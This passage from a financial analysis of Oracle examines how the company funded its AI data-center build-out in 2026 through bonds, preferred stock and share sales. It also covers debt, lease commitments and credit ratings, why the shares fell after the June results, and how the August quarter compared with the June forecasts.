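| Operating cash flow without prepayments | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| New debt and equity | 47.7 | about 40 |
| Other, mainly the sale of the Ampere stake | 4.8 | – |
| **Total sources** | **79.9** | **67.4** |
| Change in cash | +20.5 | –16.1 |
| Cash at the end of May | 31.3 | about 15 |

The table leaves prepayments out of operating cash flow to avoid counting them twice, since net cash outlay already subtracts them.

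In fiscal 2026, Oracle spent $32 billion more on equipment, dividends and debt repayments than its operations brought in. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, so its cash almost tripled despite free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion. Oracle had in effect raised part of the money for fiscal 2027 a year early, so it could plan to raise less in 2027 even though its needs were $24 billion higher.

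Operating cash flow will probably grow, since Oracle expects $23 billion more revenue. If it grew 32% again before prepayments, Oracle would end the year with about $24 billion in cash. It would have to grow 59% to keep cash at $31 billion. However, rent and interest come out of operating cash flow, and both are rising.

In July, the rating agency S&P forecast a cash-flow deficit of roughly $42 billion for fiscal 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*). That is close to the table's figure of about minus $43 billion for operating cash flow minus net cash outlay. The two measures differ slightly because S&P's probably excludes the short-term cash from manufacturers.

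Oracle also has a $10 billion bank credit line that runs until March 2031 and had borrowed nothing from it by the end of May. Oracle said in its annual report that its cash, operations and available financing would cover its needs for at least twelve months, and that it could delay some of its capital spending.

### What was new on 10 June

Oracle (2026) announced on 1 February that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during calendar 2026. About half would come from a single bond sale and the rest from preferred stock and new common shares. The money would pay for data centers to serve customers that had already signed contracts.

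| Financing | Amount | Announced | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $25 billion | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $5 billion | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| At-the-market share offering | $20 billion | February 2026 | June to August 2026 |
| Further debt and equity | $20 billion | June 2026 | Priced in November 2026 |

By June, Oracle had completed the bond and preferred stock sales but had not sold any shares through the at-the-market offering. The $40 billion plan it announced on 10 June included that $20 billion offering, so only the other $20 billion was new (Chowdhry, 2026, *Oracle: Planned Capital Raise Expands To $40 Billion*). The $50 billion and $40 billion plans cover overlapping periods and together total $70 billion, because both include the share offering.

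Oracle also said in June that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026. It had said the same about bonds in February.

### The mandatory convertible preferred stock

Preferred stock pays a fixed dividend, and its holders are paid before common shareholders. Mandatory convertible preferred stock turns into common shares on a set date, usually about three years after the sale. Oracle never has to repay the $5 billion in cash, so rating agencies generally treat such stock largely as equity.

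Oracle's pays 6.5% a year, or $325 million. IFR's *Oracle takes bottom up approach to funding 2026 capex* gives a starting share price of $160.06 and a conversion premium of 25%, which puts the upper price at about $200. In the standard design, the number of shares depends on where the price stands at conversion:

- At $160.06 or below, holders receive about 31 million shares, even if those are worth less than $5 billion.
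- Between $160.06 and $200, they receive shares worth $5 billion.
- At $200 or above, they receive about 25 million shares, even if those are worth more than $5 billion.

Holders therefore bear the loss if the price falls, and the dividend compensates them for that risk. The shares closed the week of the sale at $136.48, low enough to expose holders to a loss. At $116, the price of the November share sale, 31 million shares would be worth about $3.6 billion.

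### The at-the-market offering

In an at-the-market offering, a company sells new shares in small amounts on the open market at the current price. It can choose when to sell, but it does not know in advance how many shares it will need to issue. At a lower price, it must issue more shares to raise the same money, so each existing share represents a smaller part of the company, an effect called dilution.

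The table compares the new shares with the 2.915 billion that Oracle used to calculate earnings per share for the May quarter.

| Share price | New shares needed for $20 billion | Increase in share count |
|---|---|---|
| $201, before the June results | 100 million | 3.4% |
| $184, the day after | 109 million | 3.7% |
| $125, in late July | 160 million | 5.5% |

If Oracle has 3.4% more shares and the same profit, its earnings per share will be about 3.3% lower. Based on Oracle's forecast of $8.05 a share, that would be a reduction of about 26 cents over a full year, though Oracle probably allowed for the new shares in that forecast.

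Oracle reported in September that it had completed the offering during the quarter to August, receiving $19.9 billion after costs of about $90 million. It did not give the average sale price in its results release. The number of shares outstanding on 12 June was almost the same as at the end of May, so Oracle probably sold nearly all the new shares after the price had fallen. If it sold them at $125 to $184 each, it issued 109 million to 160 million shares.

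Oracle could have sold shares at higher prices before the results, but selling just before announcing a much larger spending plan would have created legal risk. Companies generally avoid selling shares while they hold important unpublished information.

### No more debt until 2027?

Oracle's June statement implied that any new bonds would come between January and May 2027. Until then, Oracle would rely on the share offering, its operations and its existing cash. If it spent evenly through the year and its operating cash flow did not grow, it would have had about $19 billion left at the end of December. That was enough cash to wait, but Oracle would then have needed to borrow on whatever terms the market offered in those five months.

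Oracle priced $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of new shares on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). That was at least two months earlier than investors would have expected from Oracle's June statement, though the statement was an expectation and not a binding promise. Oracle had held $36.4 billion of cash at the end of August, so it was not about to run out.

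Five days earlier, Oracle had set a limit of $20 billion on new financing from the capital markets through fiscal 2030, not counting the completed share offering or the refinancing of old debt. Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, pointed out how quickly Oracle used it up. Oracle stayed within the limit, and had said when setting it that it expected to raise $10 billion of equity and $10 billion of debt. The amount also matches the $20 billion left in June's plan, so the total for fiscal 2027 was still $40 billion.

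The limit will matter more in fiscal 2028. Oracle expects capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion* (2026), but it has already used its full allowance for both years. If net cash outlay were again $70 billion and Oracle refinanced all maturing debt, it would need more than $60 billion of operating cash flow before prepayments, over twice the fiscal 2026 figure, even after spending its last $15 billion of cash.

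Oracle will therefore need much higher cash flow or a lower net outlay in fiscal 2028. It expects help from customers paying in advance or supplying their own hardware, and from vendor financing, which lets it pay suppliers for equipment over time. Vendor financing reduces the cash Oracle needs at the start, but Oracle still owes the money.

### What the November money cost

Oracle raised $10 billion in November by selling 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price before the announcement. At $201, the price before the June results, it would have needed to sell only about 50 million shares. The November sale, the at-the-market offering and the preferred stock bring the total dilution from Oracle's 2026 financing to between 7.8% and 9.5%, if the preferred stock converts into the maximum number of shares.

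The February and November bonds have similar repayment dates, so their interest rates are easy to compare.

| Bonds due in | February 2026 rate | November 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4.55% | 7.00% |
| 2031 | 4.95% | 7.45% |
| 2033 | 5.35% | 7.85% |
| 2036 (February) or 2037 (November) | 5.70% | 8.00% |
| 2046 | 6.55% | 8.65% |

The November bonds pay an average of 7.8%, or about $780 million a year. At February's rates, Oracle would pay about $240 million a year less. A rise this large in nine months suggests that lenders saw Oracle as riskier, though some of it may come from changes in interest rates generally.

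Higher interest rates leave Oracle a smaller margin if a project earns less than expected. Borrowing at 7.8% costs Oracle about 6.2% after tax relief at 20%. That is well below the 12% to 17% return estimated earlier for a project whose chips last five or six years, but above the 5% return if they last only four.

### Debt and interest

Oracle's borrowings rose 40% in fiscal 2026, from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion. Quarterly interest rose 47% to $1.4 billion, or 23% of operating income, up from 19% a year earlier.

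At the end of May, Oracle still held much of the borrowed money in cash and marketable securities. Net debt, which subtracts those holdings, rose 20% to about $98 billion. Non-GAAP operating income before depreciation, a rough measure of the cash available to pay interest, rose 26% to $36.5 billion, so net debt did not grow relative to that measure in fiscal 2026. On the assumptions in the sources-and-uses table, with the November mix of bonds and shares, net debt would reach about $117 billion in May 2027.

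The repayment schedule is also manageable. The amounts below cover all of Oracle's borrowings at the end of May 2026.

| Fiscal year | Due |
|---|---|
| 2027 | $7.2 billion |
| 2028 | $10.1 billion |
| 2029 | $5.5 billion |
| 2030 | $7.3 billion |
| 2031 | $9.8 billion |
| Later | $90.3 billion |

More than two-thirds of the debt is due after fiscal 2031, and most of it has a fixed rate, so higher market rates will affect Oracle's interest bill only gradually. The $10.1 billion due in fiscal 2028 includes most of a $5.1 billion bank loan that Oracle can extend by up to two years.

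Oracle's bank credit line requires a measure of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization to be at least three times its net interest expense. The agreement has its own definitions, but on the figures above the ratio was about eight, even without deducting interest income from interest expense. At fiscal 2026 earnings, interest would have to rise to around $12 billion a year before Oracle came close to the limit.

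By the end of August, Oracle had repaid another $4.2 billion, reducing its borrowings to $125.3 billion. The November bonds more than reversed that reduction.

### The $260 billion of future leases

Oracle's debt figures leave out most of what it has promised to pay for data centers. Companies record a lease on the balance sheet only when it starts. At the end of May, Oracle had recorded $37.9 billion of lease liabilities and had another $260 billion of commitments, almost all for data centers, on leases that had not started. Oracle expected those leases to start between the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029 and to last 15 to 19 years.

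Spread evenly over that period, $260 billion is $14 billion to $17 billion a year. Oracle paid about $3 billion in rent in fiscal 2026. Once all the leases have started, it would owe nearly $20 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the revenue it has targeted for fiscal 2029.

The $260 billion is presumably the sum of all future rent, so comparing it directly with debt overstates the burden, because a payment due in 2040 weighs less than one due today. At the 5.7% rate Oracle uses for its existing leases, equal payments over 17 years would be worth about $160 billion when the leases start, which is still more than all of Oracle's borrowings.

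Oracle starts paying rent on each site only when it receives the site, which should then bring in revenue. The greater risk is that customer contracts will end before the leases do. A five-year contract like OpenAI's would end with at least two-thirds of the rent on a 15-year lease still to be paid.

Oracle had also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of a landlord's borrowing, which was due in September 2026. After the end of May, it agreed to buy $19 billion of cloud equipment under five-year commitments. Some of that equipment is probably already in the capital spending plan, so adding the $19 billion to the table of uses could count some of it twice.

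### Credit ratings

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They call stronger borrowers "investment grade" and weaker ones "speculative grade", or junk. Many pension funds and insurers can hold little or no junk debt, so a company that loses its investment-grade rating has fewer potential lenders.

| Agency | Rating | Outlook | Steps above junk | Latest known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
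| Moody's | Baa2 | Negative | 2 | Affirmed 2 November 2026 |
| Fitch | BBB | Stable | 2 | Affirmed 2 November 2026 |
| S&P | BBB– | Stable | 1 | Lowered from BBB in July 2026 |

The Moody's and Fitch ratings come from reports by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) and *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). The S&P rating comes from Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). A negative outlook means the agency may lower the rating, but a one-step cut by Moody's would still leave Oracle at investment grade.

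S&P said it had underestimated how much Oracle would need to invest, according to Quirke. It also estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of the backlog and called that a key credit risk. Fitch was less concerned in November, citing more than $37 billion of cash and securities. Both views are reasonable, because Oracle has plenty of cash for the next few months, but S&P is worried about whether one customer can support commitments that last much longer.

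Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, thought S&P had not gone far enough. Koharki accepted that agencies could give companies time to prove a business model but argued that the numbers also had to make sense. The leases are a good reason to take this criticism seriously, because the case for S&P's rating depends on Oracle's contracted revenue arriving before most of the new rent comes due.

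In December 2025, Doug Kehring called keeping Oracle's investment-grade rating a "foundational principle", and Oracle repeated the commitment in its February plan. Oracle was still investment grade as of November, but closer to losing that status than before. Its sale of $10 billion of shares at a discount suggests that it was willing to dilute shareholders to avoid more debt. The other large cloud companies are much further from losing investment grade. In July, Microsoft was rated AAA, Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA on S&P's scale.

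### The price of insuring Oracle's debt

Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. If a default would wipe out 60% of the debt's value and the chance of default is 5% a year, a yearly fee of 3% of the insured debt would cover the seller's expected losses. Sellers usually charge more than their expected losses because they want to be paid for taking the risk, so estimates of the chance of default based on the fee alone tend to be too high.

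Swap fees and bond prices change every day, while agencies may leave a rating unchanged for months. In July, bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). By late November, credit traders were treating Oracle as a junk borrower despite its investment-grade ratings (Scott, 2026, *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) And SpaceX*). The rates on the November bonds were consistent with this. Oracle was already losing much of the cheaper borrowing that investment-grade ratings usually bring.

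## Why did the shares fall after good results?

Oracle's shares closed at $184.10 on 11 June 2026, down 8.5% from $201.26 the day before, even though the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 2.5%. The most likely reason is that Oracle planned to spend far more than analysts expected without raising its revenue forecasts. But investors learned about the spending, the financing and the lower margins on the same evening, so no one can say exactly how much each contributed.

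### From $201 to $184

Oracle published its results after US trading closed on 10 June, and its conference call began at 5 p.m. New York time. Each fall in the table is relative to that day's closing price of $201.26. Prices marked "about" are calculated from the percentages.

| Time | Fall | Price | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June, before the call | 5% | about $191 | Results and the $40 billion financing plan |
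| 10 June, after the call | 9% | about $183 | Capital-spending plan and lower gross margin |
| 11 June, 6:42 a.m. | 7.2% | $186.70 | Nothing from Oracle |
| 11 June, morning session | 12.6% | about $176 | Nothing from Oracle |
| 11 June, midday | 11% | about $179 | Nothing from Oracle |
| 11 June, close | 8.5% | $184.10 | A market rally on news about Iran |

The first figure is from *Oracle beats on earnings, but stock drops*, a CNBC report published before the call. The early-morning price is from Reuters' *Oracle slides as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* (2026), and the 12.6% is from StockStory's *Why Oracle (ORCL) Stock Is Down Today* (2026). The two closing prices are from trade.var.gg's *ORCL FY2026-Q4 earnings* (2026). An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) also reported an 8.5% fall at the close.

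At midday, Reuters' *Oracle shares slide as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* put the loss at around $72 billion of Oracle's $578.8 billion market value. By the close, the loss had shrunk to about $49 billion.

The same report and CNBC's *Oracle shares tumble 11% on increased capital raise, cash concerns* said that Oracle was heading for its biggest one-day fall since January 2025. That would have been true if the shares had stayed 12% down, but they closed down 8.5%, a smaller fall than the 11% drop on 11 December 2025.

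Oracle's shares probably recovered some of their losses that afternoon mostly because the wider market rose. US shares jumped after President Donald Trump called off planned strikes on Iran, according to Associated Press' *US stocks jump, and oil prices fall* (2026). At midday the Nasdaq 100 was up 1.1% and Oracle was down 11%, according to Benzinga's *Chips Lead Nasdaq 100 Rebound, Oracle Sinks 11%* (2026). The index closed up 3.3%. From midday to the close, the index gained about 2% and Oracle about 3%, so without the Iran news Oracle might have ended the day down 10% or more.

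### How a better forecast can lower a share price

Investors value a share by estimating how much cash the company will eventually have for its owners, then discounting that cash because future money is worth less than money today. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay $100 today for $110 in one year or $121 in two.

A hypothetical company has one billion shares and no debt. It plans to spend $10 billion on equipment today and expects to have $20 billion of cash a year for its owners, indefinitely, from the end of the third year. It then announces that it will instead spend $30 billion today, raising $10 billion of that by selling new shares, and that it expects 1% more cash in later years.

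| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash from the third year | $20.0 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Value of that cash today, at 10% | $165 billion | $167 billion |
| Minus spending today | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Plus money from new shares | 0 | $10 billion |
| Value of the company | $155 billion | $147 billion |
| Number of shares | 1.00 billion | 1.07 billion |
| Value per share | $155 | $137 |

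The forecast is better, but each share is worth 12% less. To keep the value at $155, the company would have had to raise its forecast of cash in later years by 12%, to $22.4 billion a year.

Most of the loss comes from the spending. The company receives $10 billion for the new shares, so the sale costs existing shareholders nothing if the price is fair. If the company could get only $120 a share instead of $137, each share would be worth about $1.30 less.

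Greater doubt can also lower the share price even if forecasts stay the same, because investors want a higher return for taking more risk. If they now wanted a return of 10.5%, up from 10% before the announcement, the shares would be worth 6% less.

After the results, Morningstar cut its estimate of the shares' fair value by 6%, from $220 to $207, mainly because it now expected higher capital spending.

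### What investors knew before the call

The shares fell the first 5% before Oracle gave a capital-spending forecast for fiscal 2027. Investors already had Oracle's release, which included the results, the overshoot in fiscal 2026 spending and the plan to raise about $40 billion. In an early Reuters report, Babu (2026) linked the 5% fall to the fundraising plan.

More than half of that evening's fall therefore came before the spending forecast. But the financing plan was a clue about spending, because a company that needs $40 billion from investors will probably build a lot. Some investors may have sold because they guessed the forecast.

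The shares lost roughly another 4% during or soon after the call. Moomoo's transcript shows that Maxson gave the capital-spending forecast, the financing plan and the warning about gross margin in one short passage, so even a minute-by-minute price record might not separate their effects. After-hours trading is also thin, so a few large orders can move the price.

### More spending for the same revenue

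Bernstein analysts Moerdler, Valliji and Tang (2026) thought the spending forecast was the main surprise. In *Oracle 4Q26*, they called it the "sticker shock", although they thought Oracle had executed well.

The size of the surprise depends on which forecast investors used. The LSEG consensus was far below Oracle's plan for reported capex, but SiliconANGLE gave a higher consensus of $71.8 billion, slightly more than the $70 billion of capex that Oracle itself expected to fund. An investor who compared those two figures would have seen no overshoot.

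Oracle also didn't promise more revenue from the higher spending. It kept its $90 billion revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 and confirmed but didn't raise its growth targets for 2030. The unchanged 2027 forecast is weak evidence that the extra spending was wasteful, because many of the data centers will open after that year. The unchanged 2030 targets are more worrying, because any analysts who had assumed Oracle could reach them with less equipment now had to lower their estimates of the cash left for shareholders.

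Oracle's growing backlog was about $45 billion larger than analysts had expected, so the company may eventually earn more than its targets imply. But shareholders would have to wait years for that revenue, while most of the extra spending would come within twelve months.

### Did the new financing cause the fall?

Investors had reasons to dislike the financing plan even without the spending forecast. Oracle's shares also fell in February, when the company announced plans to raise up to $50 billion, and investors worried about dilution, debt and low returns, according to Computing's *Oracle's latest $50bn AI bet rattles investors* (2026).

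Investors were also wary of share sales that week. Shares in Super Micro Computer, which sells AI servers, fell 28% on 10 June after it announced plans to raise $7 billion from common and convertible preferred stock, as Newsday (2026) reported. Super Micro is much smaller than Oracle, so its sale was more dilutive, and AI shares in general were also falling that day.

Only $20 billion of Oracle's $40 billion plan was new, and that was about 3.5% of the company's market value before the results. Even if Oracle had raised the full $20 billion by selling shares, ordinary dilution would explain less than half of the 8.5% fall. Selling shares at a fair price need not reduce the value of existing shares at all.

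The $40 billion plan may have surprised investors more than its size suggests. Dolphin Research wrote that completing the earlier $50 billion program had eased funding worries, but Oracle had not sold any of the $20 billion of common shares in that program. Investors who thought the fundraising was over would have seen the whole $40 billion as new.

### Were the results themselves a disappointment?

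Total revenue and earnings beat expectations, but cloud revenue was less than 1% below forecast. D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria called the quarter mixed, though a miss that small is unlikely to have caused much of the fall on its own.

The margin forecast was a more serious problem. Stifel's analysts said Maxson's comments implied a larger fall in gross margin than they had modeled, according to StockStory. Oracle's earnings forecast for fiscal 2027 was still slightly above the consensus, so cuts to other costs would have to offset the lower gross margin. Cost cuts can do that for a year or two, but if data centers have lower margins than expected even when they are full, Oracle's profits will be lower for much longer.

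The shares had also gained about 48% in two months, then lost about 13% in the week before the results, according to Parameter. Dolphin Research thought the rally had raised expectations to a level that a mixed quarter was likely to miss. This could explain why investors reacted strongly to small disappointments, though it doesn't show which disappointment mattered most.

Oracle's free cash flow was already negative before these results, and the yearly figure was slightly better than three months earlier. So investors who sold because of cash flow were probably reacting to what the company's plan implied for the next few years.

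### What about OpenAI?

Oracle's reliance on OpenAI worried some analysts. Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir told SiliconANGLE that Oracle had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket" and that OpenAI was no longer the clear leader in AI.

But investors had known about the OpenAI contract for months, and Oracle's June results, which included large new contracts from four customers, gave them no clear reason to think Oracle had become more dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI may have affected the shares indirectly. If investors already doubted that OpenAI could pay, they would have worried more when Oracle announced plans to buy more equipment, some of it to serve OpenAI.

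### Technology shares rose that day

The wider fall in technology shares came on 10 June, before Oracle reported. The Nasdaq lost 2% that day and Oracle lost 2.2%, falling from $205.81 to $201.26. Oracle's 8.5% drop after the results was in addition to that loss.

On 11 June, the S&P 500 rose 1.8% and the Nasdaq 2.5%, according to the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/11/2026* (2026). Oracle's shares therefore did about 11 percentage points worse than the Nasdaq.

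Software shares fell while chipmakers rallied, according to Barchart's *Stocks Settle Sharply Higher on Middle East Peace Hopes* (2026). In Europe, where UBS Global Wealth Management had downgraded the technology sector, SAP fell 4.4% and Capgemini 3.6%. In the US, Salesforce fell 1.3%, according to Ramesh. Reuters and Ramesh both said that the fall in Oracle's shares had hurt these companies, so general weakness in software probably explains only a small part of Oracle's decline.

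The rise in chip shares also makes it unlikely that investors had turned against AI spending in general. Lam Research and KLA, which make equipment for chip factories and benefit when cloud companies buy more chips, each gained more than 12%. AI shares had also begun to recover that morning, before the Iran news. Investors were evidently still willing to own companies that earn money from data center construction, but were less sure about a company that had to pay for it.

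### December, March and June compared

Oracle's previous two results help to separate the explanations.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-spending forecast | Raised by $15 billion | Unchanged | Far above the consensus for reported capex |
| Revenue forecast | Unchanged for fiscal 2026, $4 billion more expected in fiscal 2027 | Raised for fiscal 2027 | Unchanged for fiscal 2027 |
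| Financing plan | Not yet announced | Unchanged since February | $20 billion added |
| Investors' reaction | Shares fell 11% | Favorable | Shares fell 8.5% |

In December, the shares fell to $198.85, and the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years rose to about 1.41% of the amount insured, the highest since 2009, according to Ford and King. J.P. Morgan's Mark Murphy wrote at the time that investors kept expecting new spending to produce revenue faster than it did. Oracle had not yet announced its 2026 financing plan, so higher spending can apparently cause a large fall even without such an announcement. However, investors could already guess that Oracle would have to borrow, and cloud revenue was slightly below forecast in December too.

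Investors welcomed Oracle's March results, according to Gerut's report in Fortune. J.P. Morgan upgraded the stock from neutral to overweight the next day but cut its price target from $230 to $210, according to MarketBeat (2026). Free cash flow was about as negative in March as in June, and Oracle already depended heavily on OpenAI. These problems were not enough to make the shares fall in March, when Oracle kept its spending forecast and raised its revenue target.

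The pattern fits the view that investors mainly objected to higher spending without enough extra revenue. Three results are too few to prove this, and the share price was different before each one. But the results make it unlikely that negative cash flow or OpenAI alone explains the fall in June.

### The loss was larger than one year's extra spending

If investors had expected Oracle to spend the LSEG consensus amount in fiscal 2027 and thought it would waste every dollar above that, this would explain a loss of up to $27 billion. Oracle's market value fell by about $49 billion, and ended $64 billion below where it would have been had it risen with the Nasdaq.

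Investors must therefore have changed their minds about more than just one year's spending. They may have expected higher spending after fiscal 2027, lower margins or further share sales. They may also have wanted a higher return because Oracle had more debt and relied on OpenAI. Each of these would lower the share price, so the price alone isn't enough to tell which mattered most.

### Rivals with their own cash

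Amazon and Microsoft can pay for much of their construction with cash from their existing businesses. Russ Mould, investment director at the broker AJ Bell, told Reuters that Oracle had neither large cash reserves nor huge cash flows when the spending began, which left it "more at the mercy of markets". If investors become nervous, Oracle has to pay more to raise money, which makes its data centers less profitable.

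Newsday reported on 11 June that investors had recently marked down other companies too for announcing heavy AI spending, so having their own cash does not fully protect those companies. Investors have doubts across the industry about whether the spending will pay off, but Oracle also has to worry about funding it.

Oracle's shares were not especially cheap before the fall, at 24.6 times expected earnings for the next twelve months, compared with 20.5 for Microsoft and 25.2 for Amazon, according to LSEG data published by Reuters. At the closing price of $184.10, Oracle's ratio would have been about 22.5. interactive investor's *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous* noted that the ratio was also above its three-year and ten-year averages.

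Investors were paying more for a dollar of Oracle's expected profit than for a dollar of Microsoft's, even though Oracle's free cash flow was negative. They must have expected Oracle to grow much faster, so any sign that growth would cost more was likely to hurt the shares.

### What the analysts thought

Most analysts who published targets thought the shares were worth more than $184.10, but they disagreed widely about how much more. The targets below come from Morningstar, Ramesh, Parameter and, for Piper Sandler, MarketBeat (2026). Morningstar's figure is its estimate of fair value today, while brokers' targets are usually for the price about a year ahead.

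| Firm | Position | Value or target | Above the 11 June close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar | Fairly valued | $207 | 12% |
| Piper Sandler | Overweight | $225, raised from $210 | 22% |
| Bank of America | Buy | $240, set before the results | 30% |
| Bernstein | Outperform | $325, raised from $319 | 77% |
| Citigroup | Buy | $330 | 79% |
| Guggenheim | Buy | $400 | 117% |

Guggenheim emphasized the rise in backlog and told clients to buy aggressively while the price was low. Citigroup was concerned about gross margin but saw "more positives than negatives", citing Oracle's financial discipline, according to Stocktwits' *ORCL Stock Tumbles 10% Despite Earnings Beat*. Piper Sandler expected investors to keep debating Oracle but was optimistic about growth in customers' use of AI. Bank of America recommended the shares despite its high estimate of OpenAI's share of the backlog.

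Morningstar thought the spending would bring in a lot of revenue, but that the part not covered by prepayments and new financing would use up most of Oracle's operating cash flow and push its balance sheet "to its limit". Citizens JMP Securities also pointed to pressure on gross margins and said the faster construction raised questions about funding and returns.

Melius Research doubted that Oracle could keep to its spending plan if OpenAI or Anthropic offered it more business. It also warned that competitors could take market share if Oracle slowed down. If Melius is right, Oracle can't easily reassure investors by cutting spending, because it would give up some of the growth they are paying for. J.P. Morgan saw the spending as a necessary trade-off for faster long-term growth, provided Oracle's cloud business kept growing faster than those of its larger rivals.

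The case for buying the shares depends mostly on revenue several years away, while the cautious analysts gave more weight to the money Oracle had to find first. So both groups could accept the same forecasts for fiscal 2027 and still disagree about the shares. The many buy ratings are weak evidence that investors overreacted, because analysts had also recommended Oracle through earlier falls. Reinicke (2026), in *Wall Street Is Bullish on Oracle, But Investors Aren't Buying It*, found that 41 of 51 analysts rated Oracle a buy even after the shares had fallen 14% in six trading sessions.

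## Did Oracle's later results bear out the June forecasts?

Oracle's first-quarter results mostly bore out the June forecasts. In the three months to August 2026, Oracle slightly beat its revenue forecast and easily beat its earnings forecast, but it delivered 10% to 15% less data-center capacity than it had expected. It also spent $28.5 billion on equipment, so spending has to fall by about 25% to stay within the plan for the year. In October, Oracle said it expected free cash flow to turn positive between December 2027 and May 2028, the first time it had given a date.

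### The quarter to August 2026

Oracle reported its first-quarter results on 10 September.

| Measure | June forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 27% to 29% | 30% |
| Cloud revenue growth | 58% to 64% | 62% |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $1.72 to $1.76 | $1.92 |
| New data-center capacity | Nearly 1 gigawatt | 850 megawatts |

First-quarter revenue was $19.3 billion. It grew 29.6% before rounding, which put it only about $90 million above the top of Oracle's forecast range. Cloud infrastructure revenue grew 121% to $7.4 billion, compared with 93% growth in the May quarter, and made up 38% of Oracle's total. Oracle's revenue had never before risen from the fourth quarter to the following first quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*.

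The earnings beat was much larger, at 18 cents above the middle of the range. Part of it came from Oracle's non-GAAP tax rate, which fell to 16.9% from 20.5% a year earlier. At the old rate, Oracle would have earned about $1.84 a share, still well above the forecast. Non-GAAP earnings exclude restructuring charges, which fell to $94 million from $823 million in the May quarter, so the adjusted figure left out less than it had in June.

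Maxson's warning about gross margin also proved correct. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of cloud, software, hardware and services, fell to 60% from 67% a year earlier. Depreciation more than doubled, to $3.2 billion. Yet the non-GAAP operating margin stayed at 42%, because revenue grew quickly while Oracle cut sales and marketing costs by 12% and research and development costs by 4%.

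### Where capacity fell short

The 850 megawatts included more than 300,000 GPUs and was almost three times what Oracle had delivered in the May quarter. It was still 100 to 150 megawatts short of the forecast, depending on how one reads "nearly" a gigawatt.

Abilene was close to schedule. Magouyrk's June figures implied that Oracle would have delivered 77% of the campus by about September, and AlphaSense put the delivered share at 75%, or six of the eight buildings. Most of the shortfall must therefore have come from other sites.

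At Morningstar's estimate of $10 billion of yearly revenue per gigawatt, the missing capacity would bring in $250 million to $375 million a quarter. That is too little to endanger the $90 billion revenue forecast if Oracle catches up soon. Demand doesn't appear to be the problem, since Oracle renewed or resold GPU capacity at prices 20% higher than in the previous contracts.

### How prepayments lifted cash flow

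Operating cash flow was $23.1 billion, up 184% from a year earlier. Almost half of it was money customers had paid in advance for hardware.

| In billions of dollars | Quarter to August 2025 | Quarter to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 8.1 | 23.1 |
| Customer prepayments included in it | 0 | 11.4 |
| Operating cash flow without prepayments | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Reported capex | 8.5 | 28.5 |
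| Free cash flow | –0.4 | –5.4 |
| Net cash outlay | 6.5 | 18.0 |

Excluding the prepayments, operating cash flow grew 44%, which is a better guide to the business's performance. Prepayments distort free cash flow less because that measure also subtracts what Oracle spends on chips with the prepaid money.

Oracle's "other non-current liabilities" rose by $12 billion in the quarter, to $28.2 billion. Customer prepayments probably account for most of the increase, since Oracle still owes those customers the service.

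Free cash flow over the latest four quarters was minus $28.7 billion, compared with minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle's cash, including restricted cash, still rose by $7.6 billion because the company completed its $20 billion share offering. Without the offering, cash would have fallen by about $12 billion.

### What is left of the $90 billion to $95 billion

Oracle kept its capital-spending plan in September, although it had used 30% to 32% of it in one quarter.

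| In billions of dollars | Fiscal 2027 plan | First quarter | Average for each remaining quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capex | 90 to 95 | 28.5 | 20.5 to 22.2 |
| Funded by customers and manufacturers | 20 to 25 | 10.5 | 3.2 to 4.8 |
| Net cash outlay | about 70 | 18.0 | about 17.3 |

If Oracle kept spending at the first-quarter rate, its capex for the year would be $114 billion. To meet the plan, Oracle has to cut quarterly capex by 22% to 28%. Its March 2026 forecast also implied a sharp drop, and the company then spent $5.7 billion more than forecast.

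The net figure looks safer because quarterly net outlay can stay almost unchanged. The two measures differ because customers paid so much of their share early. Manufacturers did not reduce net outlay in the quarter, since Oracle paid them $830 million more than it received from them.

Reported capex could overshoot again without Oracle borrowing more. Most of the contracts it signed in the quarter used prepayments or customers' own hardware. If more customers prepay, Oracle will buy more chips with their money, and capex could pass $95 billion while net outlay stays at $70 billion. Investors therefore have more reason to worry about a rise in net outlay than about a rise in reported capex.

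### The new forecasts for fiscal 2027

Oracle changed its revenue forecast from $90 billion to "at least $90 billion" and raised its earnings forecast from $8.05 a share to $8.10. Analysts had expected $89.5 billion and $7.75, according to Edgeman (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Updates FY 2027 Earnings Guidance*.

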